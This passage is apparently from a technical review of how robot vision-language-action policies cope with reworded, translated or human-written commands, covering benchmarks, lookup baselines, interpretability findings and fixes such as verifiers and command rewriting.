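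### The score a lookup would get

Matching by three-letter sequences picked the right training command for nearly all of Li and colleagues' Goal paraphrases. Across the four suites, it was right for 95.5% of 1,398 paraphrases, but this fell to 75.7% for the structural rewrites on Spatial, where the commands differ only in how they describe the bowl's location. Matching by sentence embedding was right for 62.9% of those rewrites.

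These figures describe matching, not robot success, but they imply a score for a lookup policy. Let r be the share of paraphrases that it matches to the right task. With C and W again standing for success with the canonical and the wrong instruction, its expected success is:

B = rC + (1 − r)W

After paraphrase training on Spatial, OpenVLA has C = 81.6% and W = 2.8%. The table compares B with the policy's measured success, in percent. The comparison is approximate because r comes from seven paraphrases of each type per task, while the robot runs used three.

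| Type of rewording | Matched to the right task (r) | Lookup (B) | Retrained OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free rephrasing | 85.7 | 70 | 83.6 |
| Synonyms | 82.9 | 68 | 82.4 |
| New sentence structure | 75.7 | 62 | 79.2 |
| Typing errors and odd capitals | 97.1 | 79 | 74.8 |
| Withheld register | 88.6 | 73 | 83.6 |

The retrained policy beat this spelling-based lookup on everything except typing errors. Before retraining, the policy succeeded with only 37.6% of the structural rewrites, far below what the lookup would have achieved.

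But the comparison unfairly favors the retrained policy, which had trained on 210 paraphrases, including the first three types in the table, while the lookup searched only the ten original commands. Li and colleagues did not calculate a fair baseline, which would search every wording in the training data. That baseline would probably come closer to the policy's score on the withheld register, since the same model wrote both the training paraphrases and the withheld ones. Developers can compute r for their own data in minutes, without running a robot.

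### Six tests

Tests for meaning can be arranged roughly by how hard they would be for a lookup policy to pass:

1. Withheld paraphrases from the model that wrote the training paraphrases. Success shows that the policy has not merely memorized exact strings.
2. Paraphrases from another model or translator. Success shows that the policy has learned more than one writer's habits.
3. Requests from people. Success shows that the policy can handle wording that users actually produce.
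4. One-word edits that keep the meaning, such as "cooktop" for "stove". Equal success with both words shows that the behaviour doesn't depend on which one the user picks.
5. One-word edits that change the meaning, such as "plate" for "stove". Completing the new task shows that the policy has not become robust by overlooking differences.
6. New combinations of familiar words, such as "put the plate on the cabinet". Success shows that the policy can use the parts of a command separately, which a lookup over whole commands can't do.

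The first four need the wrong-instruction test alongside them, because a policy that ignores language would pass them all.

### A change of translator

In *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies*, Kirouane, Giaples and Petrocheilos (2026) tested a robot policy on commands worded by a new writer. Their team at Sophea AI, a company in Athens, wanted a robot to follow Greek commands but knew of no robot recordings with commands in Greek. They had a language model, Kimi K3, write Greek versions of the LIBERO commands using a fixed glossary. Each training example carried the English or the Greek command with equal probability. Their policy used the open system Cosmos3, and they froze its multilingual language model.

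An early version of the policy succeeded in 87.8% of runs with English commands and 84.6% with Greek ones on the Long suite, but this was no evidence that it understood the Greek. When given another task's Greek command, it still completed the original task in 82.6% of runs. On the Goal suite, where the scene doesn't identify the task, it succeeded in 13.6% of runs with Greek commands, close to the 10% it would get by always doing the same task.

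That version started from a video-generating model adapted to Greek captions. Kirouane and colleagues had better results when they started from the original Cosmos3 weights. They trained this version three times, changing only the random seed, and then used a different model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, to phrase each command as a Greek speaker would. The table gives success rates on Goal in percent and drops in percentage points.

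| Commands | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, as in training | 96.4 | 95.6 | 96.6 |
| Greek, as in training | 48.6 | 80.2 | 55.2 |
| Greek, for another task | 4.4 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Greek, from the new translator | 17.8 | 55.4 | 40.8 |
| Drop with the new translator | 30.8 | 24.8 | 14.4 |
| Drop with English synonyms for objects | 2.6 | 2.2 | 9.4 |

The policy used its Greek commands, since it almost never succeeded when they were wrong. But much of its success with correct commands depended on the first translator's phrasing. The glossary's word for "stove" also means "kitchen", while the new translator used the everyday word for a hob ring.

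The new translator also mistranslated "wine rack" as "wine store". Kirouane and colleagues left the error in, because correcting it after seeing the scores would have compromised the test. Even if the error made the robot fail that task every time, it could account for only 7.4, 6.8 and 0 points of the three drops.

General sensitivity to rewording can't explain the drops either. The English synonyms changed seven of the ten commands, with swaps such as "hob" for "stove" and "cupboard" for "cabinet", and the average drop was 4.7 points. The new Greek set changed a content word in only five commands, but the average drop was 23.3 points.

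The small English loss is surprising because this policy had seen only one English phrasing per task. On LIBERO-Para, object synonyms hurt all seven policies far more. Freezing the language model may have helped this policy, although freezing π0.5's vision-language model worsened its performance on LIBERO-Para. The synonyms used here may also have been easier.

#### Seven phrasings instead of one

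Kirouane and colleagues then trained three more policies with seven Greek phrasings per task, without changing the balance of Greek and English. The new translator's wording lowered success by 12.4, 11.2 and 13.4 points, about half the earlier average. Success with English commands fell by 3.6 points.

All three runs trained with seven phrasings had smaller drops in success rate than any of the three trained with one. This evidence is limited, because with three runs per group even a perfect separation has a two-sided p-value of 0.1 (2 of the 20 possible groupings). Success rates with the new translator overlapped, ranging from 17.8% to 55.4% for one phrasing and from 39.6% to 71.4% for seven. The drops are more informative than these rates because comparing each policy with itself removes much of the variation between training runs.

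Paraphrases from the original model were as hard as the new translator's. Two withheld sets from Kimi K3 lowered success by averages of 23.8 and 23.5 points in the policies trained on one phrasing. Kirouane and colleagues had reported from a single run that such sets understated the loss, but withdrew the claim after repeating the experiment. They also withdrew a claim that success falls steadily as wording departs from the training phrasing. One policy succeeded in 42.6% of runs with mild rewordings and 78.6% with structurally distant ones. A test set from another writer is still useful because the developer has not shaped it, but it won't necessarily be harder.

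#### What the robot did instead

For one of the policies trained on a single phrasing, Kirouane and colleagues checked all ten goals at the end of each run. In 82% of the runs that failed with Greek commands, the robot had completed a different task, as it had in 79% of the failures with deliberately wrong commands. It had not done so in any of the failures with English commands, but only a handful of those 100 runs can have failed. With Greek commands, the robot had evidently kept its skill but chosen the wrong goal, as a policy would if its goals were keyed to the surface wording of commands.

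In 29 of these 42 wrong choices, the robot put the bowl on top of the cabinet. It did this eight times when told in Greek to put the wine bottle there. The commands still had some effect on the policy, however. When Kirouane and colleagues changed which wrong command went with which task, the pattern of accidental successes changed too.

#### Ninety tasks instead of ten

Ten tasks are a small sample, so the team repeated the comparison on LIBERO's other 90 tasks, which share twenty scenes. A policy that recognized the scene and picked one of its tasks at random would succeed about 22% of the time. The policy trained on both languages succeeded 62.5% of the time with English commands, 27.4% with Greek ones and 20.5% with wrong Greek ones. The gap between right and wrong Greek commands was only 6.7 to 7.1 points, but it appeared in all three runs. For policies trained on Greek alone, the gap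 was −0.3, 0.7 and 2.7 points.

When the policy's success rate under wrong commands is subtracted from its scores in both languages, its success rate in Greek is about 16% of its rate in English. Without that subtraction, its Greek rate was at least half its English rate on ten tasks.

The new translator's wording lowered success by only 1.6 points on average here. Rewording can remove only the part of the score that depends on the command, and that part was much smaller with ninety tasks than with ten, so the small drop does not mean that more tasks made the policy robust. Rewording removed about 40% of that part with ten tasks and about 23% with ninety.

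The larger suite also gave steadier results. With ten tasks, changing the random seed moved Greek success by up to 31.6 points and English success by 1.0 point. With ninety tasks, it moved Greek success by 2.4 points. Some of that steadiness may come from the larger suite's lower scores, which leave less room for variation. Still, a single run on ten tasks is a poor basis for comparing methods in a language the policy has barely learned. Training loss can't replace these tests, because it varied by 1.4% across six policies while Greek success ranged from 9.2% to 66.6%.

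Kirouane and colleagues withdrew five conclusions drawn from single runs or incomplete controls. They also had no Greek written by people, so both sets of commands could share phrasing that no Greek speaker would use. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) translates LIBERO commands into several languages, which would allow similar tests in languages other than Greek.

### A policy already trained on rephrasings

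Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, fine-tuned π0 on the Bridge recordings twice, once with the original commands and once with paraphrases. They trained a third version only on Bridge, starting from a vision-language model with no robot training. All three are available to download from Hugging Face.

The policies were tested in an extended version of SIMPLER, a simulator designed to reproduce tests on real robots. The table gives success rates in percent before and after the commands were changed.

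| Change to the command | π0 | π0 with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Less common verbs | 47.6 → 38.5 | 56.6 → 45.1 |
| Objects described instead of named | 59.8 → 43.1 | 70.5 → 41.3 |
| Negated mention of an irrelevant object | 46.5 → 22.2 | 55.2 → 33.0 |

Paraphrase training raised success on the unchanged commands by 9 to 11 points. It did not make the policy much less sensitive to changes in the commands, and the advantage disappeared when a command described an object instead of naming it ("purple object" for "eggplant"). With less common verbs, the paraphrase-trained policy brought the gripper within 5 cm of the right object in 98.6% of runs, the same rate as with the original verbs. For ordinary π0, this rate fell from 99.0% to 88.9%. Paraphrase training thus seems to have kept verb changes from disrupting the choice of object, but not the rest of the task. Each version was trained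 only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

#### How people phrase the request

Watts and Cui measured the sensitivity that remained in the paraphrase-trained version. They estimate that training on paraphrases improved its success rate on naturally worded requests by 20% in relative terms. It succeeded in only about a quarter of runs with these requests, so the gain is roughly four percentage points.

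Watts and Cui also collected requests from people, which few other studies have done. Their acquaintances watched a video of each completed task and wrote how they would ask an eight-year-old, an adult and a robot to do it. The 37 submissions came from people aged 11 to 85 and contained 392 usable phrases. None of the participants saw the original commands, and the researchers left typing errors in the phrases. The table shows the policy's success on the same twelve tasks with each kind of wording.

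| Wording | Number of phrases | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original command | 12 | 36.1% |
| Natural requests written by a model | 186 | 26.0% |
| Convoluted requests written by a model | 72 | 24.5% |
| Requests written by people | 363 | 23.0% |

The policy did no better on ordinary people's requests than on deliberately convoluted ones. It did slightly better on the language model's attempts at natural wording, so a developer who tested only on those would slightly overestimate how well it handles real requests. It scored highest on the original commands, but that figure is imprecise because there was only one phrase per task. Even so, the policy seems to have succeeded about a third less often when people used their own words, although it was trained specifically to handle rewording.

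#### One word at a time

Averages over many phrases can hide large effects in opposite directions. Watts and Cui looked for pairs of phrases that differed by a single edit, running each phrase 72 times or more. They found significant gaps on 16 tasks. For example:

- The policy succeeded in 69% of runs when told that the "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" and 8% without the word "purple". On another task, adding "purple" lowered success by 30 points.
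- Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered success by 19 points.
- "Pepsi" with a small p did 44 points better than with a capital.

As with π0.5, these are extreme cases from a wide search, but a 61-point gap is too large to dismiss as chance. A capital letter doesn't change what the user wants, and neither does the eggplant's colour when the scene has only one eggplant. On these commands, the policy therefore fails the first condition for tracking meaning, even after paraphrase training.

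#### Searching for the best wording

Watts and Cui then asked how well the policy could do with the best phrasing of each task. In each of three rounds, a vision-language model wrote 16 phrasings of a task and received the success rates of all phrasings tried so far. Watts and Cui then reran the best phrasing so that a lucky score wouldn't inflate the result. The improvement was the same from starting positions not used in the search.

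Five of the twelve tasks used only nouns that appear in the Bridge commands, and the other seven used at least one noun that does not. Success differed between these groups by 21 points with the original commands, but by only 3 points with the best phrases. Watts and Cui conclude that much of the apparent difficulty of unfamiliar tasks comes from phrasing.

The result is good evidence that the policy could already make the necessary movements, but weaker evidence about what it understood. A search through 48 phrases can find one that triggers the right movement for reasons unrelated to its meaning, much as writing "pepsi" with a lowercase p helped. If the policy tracked meaning, the best wording would have had little advantage over any other clear request. Users also can't run such a search before asking for something.

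### Edits that change the task

A policy could learn to handle all these rewordings by becoming less sensitive to small differences in wording, including some that matter. Testing for this requires editing instructions so that the task changes, then scoring the policy on the new task. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) replaced words with synonyms, which preserves the task, and swapped directions, which changes it, but compared the policies' predictions with the original demonstrations in both cases. The paper acknowledges that this shows that language influences the action, but not that it does so correctly.

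Li and colleagues' rejected paraphrases provide a rough version of the test. Before any retraining, paraphrases that a researcher had judged to change the task lowered OpenVLA's success on Goal by 55.8 points, while the accepted ones lowered it by 31.8. For OpenVLA-OFT, the drops were 17.3 and 8.6 points. Both policies therefore seem to have responded to real changes in the task. It is unclear whether paraphrase training weakens that response, because the results on Spatial were inconclusive.

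Two of the Greek commands that Kirouane and colleagues used make a cleaner comparison. Both tell the robot to put something on top of the cabinet, and they differ only in whether they name the bowl or the wine bottle. In the first and third training runs, the policy succeeded 94% of the time with the bowl and never with the bottle. In the second, it succeeded 100% of the time with the bowl and 94% with the bottle. The policy from the first run could put the bottle on the rack when told to, so the problem wasn't simply that it couldn't recognize the word for "wine bottle". A test that only reworded the bowl command would not have revealed the problem.

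Fang, Zhang and colleagues created a similar conflict by telling policies to put orange juice on a plate and adding an orange to the table. All the policies often went for the wrong object. The plate in the Goal suite would be the same kind of distraction for a robot told to use the "hot plate". Developers could build more tests by choosing synonyms that contain the name of another object in view, as long as people agree on what the command means.

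### New combinations

A policy that passes on both kinds of edit may still have learned a separate response to each trained task. Testing it on instructions that combine parts of those tasks in new ways can rule this out. For example, *Do What You Say* (2025) uses policies trained to put alphabet soup and tomato sauce in a basket, and to put orange juice in the basket. It then tests them with an instruction to put in the orange juice and the tomato sauce together.

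It helps to change one thing at a time. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) starts from trained LIBERO tasks and changes the destination, the object or the scene, or asks for an object the robot never handled in training. There are four tasks of each kind. The policies also attempt ten unchanged tasks, so that a general loss of skill isn't mistaken for a failure to combine words.

Current policies do poorly on such tests. The LIBERO-Gen benchmark in *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* includes new combinations of positions and of tasks. The best policy tested, π0.5, scored 64.0% on positions and only 21.2% on tasks. Zhou and colleagues likewise saw policies fail to join subtasks they had learned separately.

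These results don't show how much paraphrase training would help. The closest evidence comes from Guo and colleagues' experiment with colours, sizes and shapes. Going from one wording per task to five barely changed the choice of object in new combinations. This is to be expected with the imitation loss, since paraphrases add no new pairings of objects and destinations.

Failure on a new combination is also harder to interpret than success. A robot that has only pushed plates may be unable to lift one. Scoring which object the gripper approaches first, and where it then goes, helps show whether the robot had the wrong goal or lacked the skill.

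### What each outcome permits

The table assumes that the policy succeeds on its original commands.

| Outcome | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| It succeeds on paraphrases and completes the original task almost as often with a wrong instruction | It hardly uses language in these scenes, so the paraphrase result is uninformative |
| It succeeds on withheld paraphrases but not on another writer's | It has learned the first writer's phrasing |
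| It succeeds on both, but no more often than a lookup over all its training wordings | Matching to the nearest wording is enough to explain the result |
| It beats that lookup on requests from people | It can handle users' wording for trained tasks, perhaps by recognizing synonyms |
| Its average is high, but single words that don't change the task cause large swings | It still depends on surface features for some commands |
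| It tolerates edits that keep the meaning but does the old task after edits that change it | It has become too insensitive to its instructions |
| It responds correctly to both kinds of edit | It tracks meaning for the words and tasks tested |
| It also completes new combinations | It can use parts of a command separately, so a lookup over whole commands can't explain its behaviour |
| It approaches the right object in a new combination but doesn't finish | It understood at least which object to use, and may lack the movement |

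## Finding the remaining error and fixing it without new training text

When a policy fails on a reworded command, its language part may have lost the meaning, or its action part may be misusing a correct representation of the task. If the meaning was lost, more varied training text is a natural remedy. If the action part is at fault, it may be better to change how that part receives the command, or to reword the command before the policy gets it.

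### Does the right task survive rewording?

Yin and Zhang looked for the fault in the Goal suite. For each of 100 opening camera images, they had each policy predict its first movements under a handwritten paraphrase and under each of the ten canonical instructions. They then checked which canonical instruction produced the movements closest to the paraphrase's. One policy was SmolVLA, a small open VLA with about half a billion parameters. The figures are percentages.

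| Policy | Closest to the right task | Success with the paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.1 | 90 |
| VLA-Adapter | 67.5 | 56 |
| SmolVLA | 51.6 | 7 |

All three policies picked the right task more often than the 10% expected from guessing, so some information about the task evidently reaches their actions. SmolVLA's first movement matched the right task about half the time, even though it almost never finished the task. However, a lookup policy would also score well, because the paraphrases were mild ("switch the stove on") and nearly all kept the object names.

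Yin and Zhang then modified the internal processing of VLA-Adapter, a policy in which a vision-language model called Qwen passes its output to a separate action network. They ran the policy with a paraphrase and, just before the action network's last block, replaced Qwen's output for the paraphrase with its output for the canonical instruction. Success rose from 60% to 96%.

Yin and Zhang conclude that Qwen's output still contained the correct task information and that the action network mishandled it. The swap doesn't establish this, because it supplies the correct task information itself and would restore success even if the paraphrase had been gibberish. When they swapped in the output for a different task, the predicted movement shifted towards that task. The experiment therefore shows that this block controls which task the robot carries out, and that the rest of the policy works when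 the block receives familiar input.

Another of their experiments is better evidence because it only removes information. Using eight of the ten tasks, they estimated 32 directions in Qwen's output along which paraphrases consistently differed from canonical instructions. They then removed the components along those directions from the output for the other two tasks. The difference between the actions under the two wordings fell from 0.436 to 0.228, whereas removing 32 random directions left it at 0.439. Success with paraphrases rose from 55% to 90%.

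What remained after the deletion was enough to identify the task. The meaning of these phrases had therefore survived, and traces of their wording had interfered with it. However, success rose only from 11 to 18 of 20 runs. The ten tasks also share much of their vocabulary, so directions estimated on some of them may transfer more easily to the others than to tasks with new objects.

The diagnosis applies mainly to VLA-Adapter. Neither of the other two policies has one obvious place to repair. When Yin and Zhang tried similar swaps in them, the best single layer corrected only 10.5% of the difference in SmolVLA's actions and 31.3% in π0.5's.

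### When a word recalls a place

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found a related conflict inside π0.5, although they moved objects instead of rewording commands. They ran six VLAs on LIBERO-PRO tasks in which the requested object had swapped places with another, and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five policies almost always closed it where the requested object had been in training. π0.5 usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs.

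The policies differed when the scene stayed the same but the command named a different object. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and a small policy called TurboVLA still went to the original target. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the requested object had been in training. These three used the command only to retrieve a location, much as the lookup policy uses a command to retrieve a movement.

In π0.5, words can affect movement by two routes. The action module can read the words directly, or it can read the image representation, which has already taken in information from the words. Zhang, Li and colleagues blocked one route at a time in 200 runs with moved objects, using a slightly stricter definition of reaching the object:

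| Route blocked | Runs that reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| Neither | 29 |
| Through the image | 0 |
| Direct | 64 |

π0.5 could already use the picture to find the named object, but the direct route often pulled the arm back to the old location. With the objects in their original places, the policy reached the target in 199 of 200 runs even without the direct route. Both routes lead to the same place in the training data, so imitation does not train the policy to favor the route that follows the object.

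The researchers turned this finding into a correction that needs no training. π0.5 generates a movement by refining random noise in small steps, and v is the change it predicts at each step. Let v_g be the part of v that disappears when the image route to the object's name is blocked, and v_d the part that disappears when the direct route is blocked. The corrected step is:

ṽ = v + 5v_g − v_d

On the Object suite with moved objects, this raised success from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. Counterfactual Action Guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the whole command, left success with moved objects at 16.4%, presumably because it strengthens both routes.

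The same failure can have different causes. Blocking either route never made π0 reach for the moved object, and its attention to an object's name did not follow the object to its new position. Even in π0.5, the correction didn't help with barbecue sauce, a name the policy barely connected with the right bottle. If the direct route depends on the exact words used in training, weakening it might also help with synonyms, but nobody has tested this.

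### Giving the action part its own text encoding

Yin and Zhang's fix changes the policy's design and uses no paraphrases. They passed the command to T5, a frozen language model that receives no images, and fed its output to the action network along with the image features. Qwen still processed the image, but the only text it received was the fixed sentence "perform the task". They then trained a new action network on the canonical Goal instructions.

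The table gives success rates in percent on those instructions and on LIBERO-Para. The last row is ParaVLA, a policy they built with T5 and a separate image encoder instead of a vision-language model.

| Policy | Canonical | LIBERO-Para |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 | 46.8 |
| VLA-Adapter, T5 added, Qwen still given the command | 97.0 | 47.3 |
| VLA-Adapter, redesigned | 98.0 | 70.9 |
| SmolVLA | 72.0 | 4.5 |
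| SmolVLA, redesigned | 78.0 | 49.1 |
| π0.5 | 93.0 | 73.6 |
| π0.5, redesigned | 91.0 | 75.6 |
| ParaVLA | 92.0 | 72.5 |

Adding T5 barely helped while Qwen still received the command, because the model relied mainly on Qwen's encoding. When the two received conflicting commands, a wrong command to Qwen lowered success on LIBERO-Para to 5.1%, while a wrong command to T5 lowered it only to 44.0%. Either encoding was enough to identify the training tasks, and training did not favour the one that changed less when commands were reworded.

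The redesign, like paraphrase training, helped most where the original policy handled rewording badly. The gain was only two points for π0.5, which also kept its normal language input.

Yin and Zhang describe ParaVLA as almost perfectly robust, because it succeeded in 92% of runs with canonical instructions and 91% with their ten handwritten paraphrases. But on LIBERO-Para, its success rate was about 20 points below the canonical score. T5 seems to matter a great deal, because success on the handwritten paraphrases fell to 41% when Yin and Zhang replaced it with SmolVLA's language model.

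Two of their controls are harder to accept. One adds parameters but no T5, and the other puts Qwen's model in T5's place. They report that both scored exactly 46.82%, the same as the original VLA-Adapter. Three identical scores over 4,092 runs would be a strange coincidence. Their test on a real arm also reveals little about wording, because the original VLA-Adapter failed every trial even with the canonical instructions.

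### Passing the command through a few codes

*CoBoVLA* describes a policy of the same name in which the text never reaches the parts that control movement:

1. A small text encoder turns the command into six codes, each with 32 possible values.
2. A planner combines those codes with the camera images and predicts the next few motions, also as codes.
3. An actor turns the motion codes and the images into motor commands.

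If two commands receive the same six codes, the difference in wording can't affect what the robot does. To make commands with the same meaning share codes, the developers trained on pairs of paraphrases. The codes for one paraphrase had to predict the codes for the other and contain enough information for a decoder to write the other sentence.

The policy succeeded in 91.4% of runs with the canonical Goal instructions and 81.1% on LIBERO-Para, the highest score reported on that benchmark. It also completed 48.8% of 160 commands that joined two tasks, although it had never trained on two-step demonstrations. Each step was a trained task, so these commands don't test whether the policy can pair a familiar object with a new destination.

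The codes make errors traceable. The encoder gave 84.5% of the paraphrases the same codes as the canonical instruction, and with those codes the robot succeeded 91.0% of the time, about as often as with the original wording. With any other codes, it succeeded 27.2% of the time. In 181 runs the encoder produced the codes of a different Goal task, and in 175 of those the robot carried out that task. In 34 commands to put the bowl on the cabinet, the cabinet was called a "sideboard", and the encoder gave 32 of them the codes for putting the bowl on the plate.

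In CoBoVLA, almost all the harm from rewording comes from the language part, whereas Yin and Zhang attribute the harm in VLA-Adapter to its action part. The two findings don't conflict, because CoBoVLA is designed so that rewording can do harm only through the language part. The location of the fault therefore depends partly on how the developers divided the policy.

CoBoVLA may also be doing no more than matching each instruction to a known task. Suppose a program recognized the right task as often as CoBoVLA's encoder does, 84.5% of the time, and sent that task's canonical instruction to π0.5, which succeeds 97.6% of the time with those instructions. The expected score would be 0.845 × 97.6%, or about 82%, slightly above CoBoVLA's own. The developers acknowledge that they haven't compared their policy with this kind of matching, which is easier on LIBERO-Para because it has only ten underlying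 tasks.

### The same paraphrases in two designs

CoBoVLA's developers also fine-tuned SmolVLA on their collection of 27,222 paraphrases. On 200 matched runs from LIBERO-Para, SmolVLA's success rate rose from 8% to 36.5%, while CoBoVLA's was 78.5%. On the canonical instructions, SmolVLA's success rate fell from 83% to 67%.

The two policies could not use the same amount of text, so the comparison does not by itself show that design matters more than data. SmolVLA needs a demonstration for every instruction, and its fine-tuning data covered only the ten Goal tasks, which have about 1,100 of the paraphrases. CoBoVLA's encoder trains on text alone, so it could also learn from paraphrases of 221 other instructions, including 191 that nobody had demonstrated. The ability to use such text is an advantage of CoBoVLA's design, but it also gives the encoder more training data.

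SmolVLA may also have been a poor candidate for this fine-tuning. The developers did not train a control on the canonical instructions, so it is unclear whether the paraphrases or the additional training itself caused the 16-point loss. Li and colleagues' controlled experiment got a better result with OpenVLA, a much larger policy, but its paraphrases kept the object names.

These results therefore don't support Yin and Zhang's view that adding language data is an inefficient way to fix a fault in the architecture. Yin and Zhang did not compare their policies with versions trained on paraphrases. Their method relies on what T5 learned from ordinary text, and CoBoVLA gets all its robustness to rewording from generated paraphrases. The evidence better supports the conclusion that paraphrases can help more in a part of the policy that can learn from them without demonstrations.

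### Voting over several wordings

Other remedies leave the policy unchanged and do extra work when the user gives a command. Li and colleagues ran the policy on several paraphrases of the command at each step and executed the medoid, the predicted action with the smallest total distance to the others. This resembles voting over sampled answers, which often makes language models more accurate.

For OpenVLA on the Spatial suite, it recovered little of the loss:

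| Action executed | Success |
|---|---|
| From the canonical instruction | 85.6% |
| From one paraphrase | 47.6% |
| Medoid of three paraphrases | 53.2% |
| From the paraphrase with the most confident prediction | 57.6% |
| Medoid of four random samples from one paraphrase | 58.0% |
| Medoid of the canonical instruction and three paraphrases | 68.8% |

The difference between one paraphrase and the medoid of three is within the noise. Adding the canonical instruction to the vote helped, but using that instruction alone would have worked much better. A user who knew the canonical instruction would not need a vote.

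Li and colleagues explain the failure by separating two kinds of error. Let a* be a correct action, and write the action under paraphrase k as a* + b_k + ε_k. Here b_k is the bias, the consistent error that comes from using that wording, and ε_k is random error with an average of zero. If the random errors are independent, the expected squared error of the average action Ā over K paraphrases is:

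E‖Ā − a*‖² = ‖(1/K) Σₖ b_k‖² + (1/K²) Σₖ E‖ε_k‖²

The second term shrinks as K grows, but the first shrinks only if the biases point in different directions and cancel. Suppose every paraphrase shifts the arm 4 cm towards the wrong bowl and adds a random error of 3 cm. One paraphrase then gives a typical error of √(16 + 9) = 5 cm. Averaging three reduces it to √(16 + 3) ≈ 4.4 cm, and averaging more can't bring it below 4 cm.

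The formula is only a guide because the medoid isn't an average, but the results fit it. Voting over samples from a single paraphrase, which share one bias, raised success by 10.4 points but still left it 27.6 points below the canonical instruction. After Li and colleagues trained the policy on paraphrases, voting did no harm but brought no measurable benefit.

### Choosing an action with a verifier

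A vote can't correct an error that most of the candidates share, but a separate model might recognize a candidate without it. In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained such a model, a verifier called CoVer. Using the Bridge recordings and many synthetic rewordings of each instruction, it learned to score matching commands and movements higher than mismatched ones. The method still uses paraphrases, but to train the verifier instead of the policy.

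Before the robot moves, a vision-language model uses the scene image to write eight versions of the command. At each step, the policy proposes five movements for each version, and CoVer scores how well each of the 40 suits the user's original words. If s_kj is the score of movement j under version k, the program picks the version with the highest average:

S_k = (1/5) Σⱼ s_kj

It then executes the highest-scoring movement under that version.

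Kwok and colleagues tested this in the SIMPLER simulator with commands designed to make policies fail. On four familiar tasks, π0 succeeded in 41.5% of runs. Training it on paraphrases raised success to 44%, and adding CoVer raised it further to 65.5%. On three unfamiliar tasks with distracting objects, adding CoVer to the paraphrase-trained version raised success by 13 points to 62.0%. The figures imply that paraphrase training had already raised success on these tasks from 29.7% to about 49%, a larger gain than CoVer added, although Kwok and colleagues call its benefit there modest.

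Watts and Cui got the opposite result when they ran CoVer with their paraphrase-trained π0 on the twelve SIMPLER tasks they had used to compare wordings. CoVer lowered success by 2.9 points on convoluted commands, 3.2 on natural ones written by a model, and 9.7 on the original commands. With the verifier switched off, their set-up reproduced CoVer's published baseline, so a simple installation error is unlikely. The two evaluations used different tasks and commands, but the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

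Verification is also slow. With π0.5, generating and scoring 32 candidates took 873 milliseconds on a high-end graphics card, compared with 56 milliseconds for one unverified prediction.

### Rewriting the command before the robot moves

A policy may already have the skill a user wants, so another option is to find words that trigger it. *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning* (Bhatia, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach. A vision-language model proposed short commands, such as "move down and grasp", and the system learned by trial and error which ones led to success at each stage of a task. On a real arm, this took fewer than 100 attempts per task. The method improved a policy on five of LIBERO's ten Long tasks, but four remained unsolved, and each new task requires its own practice.

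Watts and Cui looked for rules that carry over to new tasks. They collected 5,453 wordings with scores for how well the paraphrase-trained π0 had handled them. Some scores came from simulated runs, and the rest from comparing the policy's predictions with recorded actions. A language model condensed the scored wordings into 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" instead of replacing it with "dish". When a user gives a command, another model rewrites it once using the rules, and the policy receives the rewritten version.

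On the same twelve tasks, which had contributed no evidence for the rules, the rules improved success by a relative 16 to 27%, depending on the type of command and the model that applied them. Because the starting rates were low, this was a gain of only about four to six percentage points. Part of the gain came from rewriting itself, since on requests written by people, the rules did 20 to 25% better than no rewriting but only 6 to 11% better than a rewriter with one generic instruction. Generic rewriting can also lower success when the user happens to choose the training wording. On the twelve original commands, success fell by roughly 5.6 percentage points.

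Watts and Cui repeated the experiment with π0.5 on LIBERO. Success on tasks from the fine-tuning data rose from 93.6% to 97.8%, and success on other tasks didn't change. The largest repair was replacing "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" with "stove", which added 45 points on about nine of the 200 test phrases. Averaged over all 200, that is roughly two points, or nearly the whole net gain.

The rules fix known mismatches between the user's vocabulary and the policy's, but the policy remains as sensitive to wording as before. They add between a few seconds and about twenty seconds before the robot starts, and no delay afterwards. A fixed rule also cannot handle a word such as "purple", which helped π0 on one eggplant task and hurt it on another.
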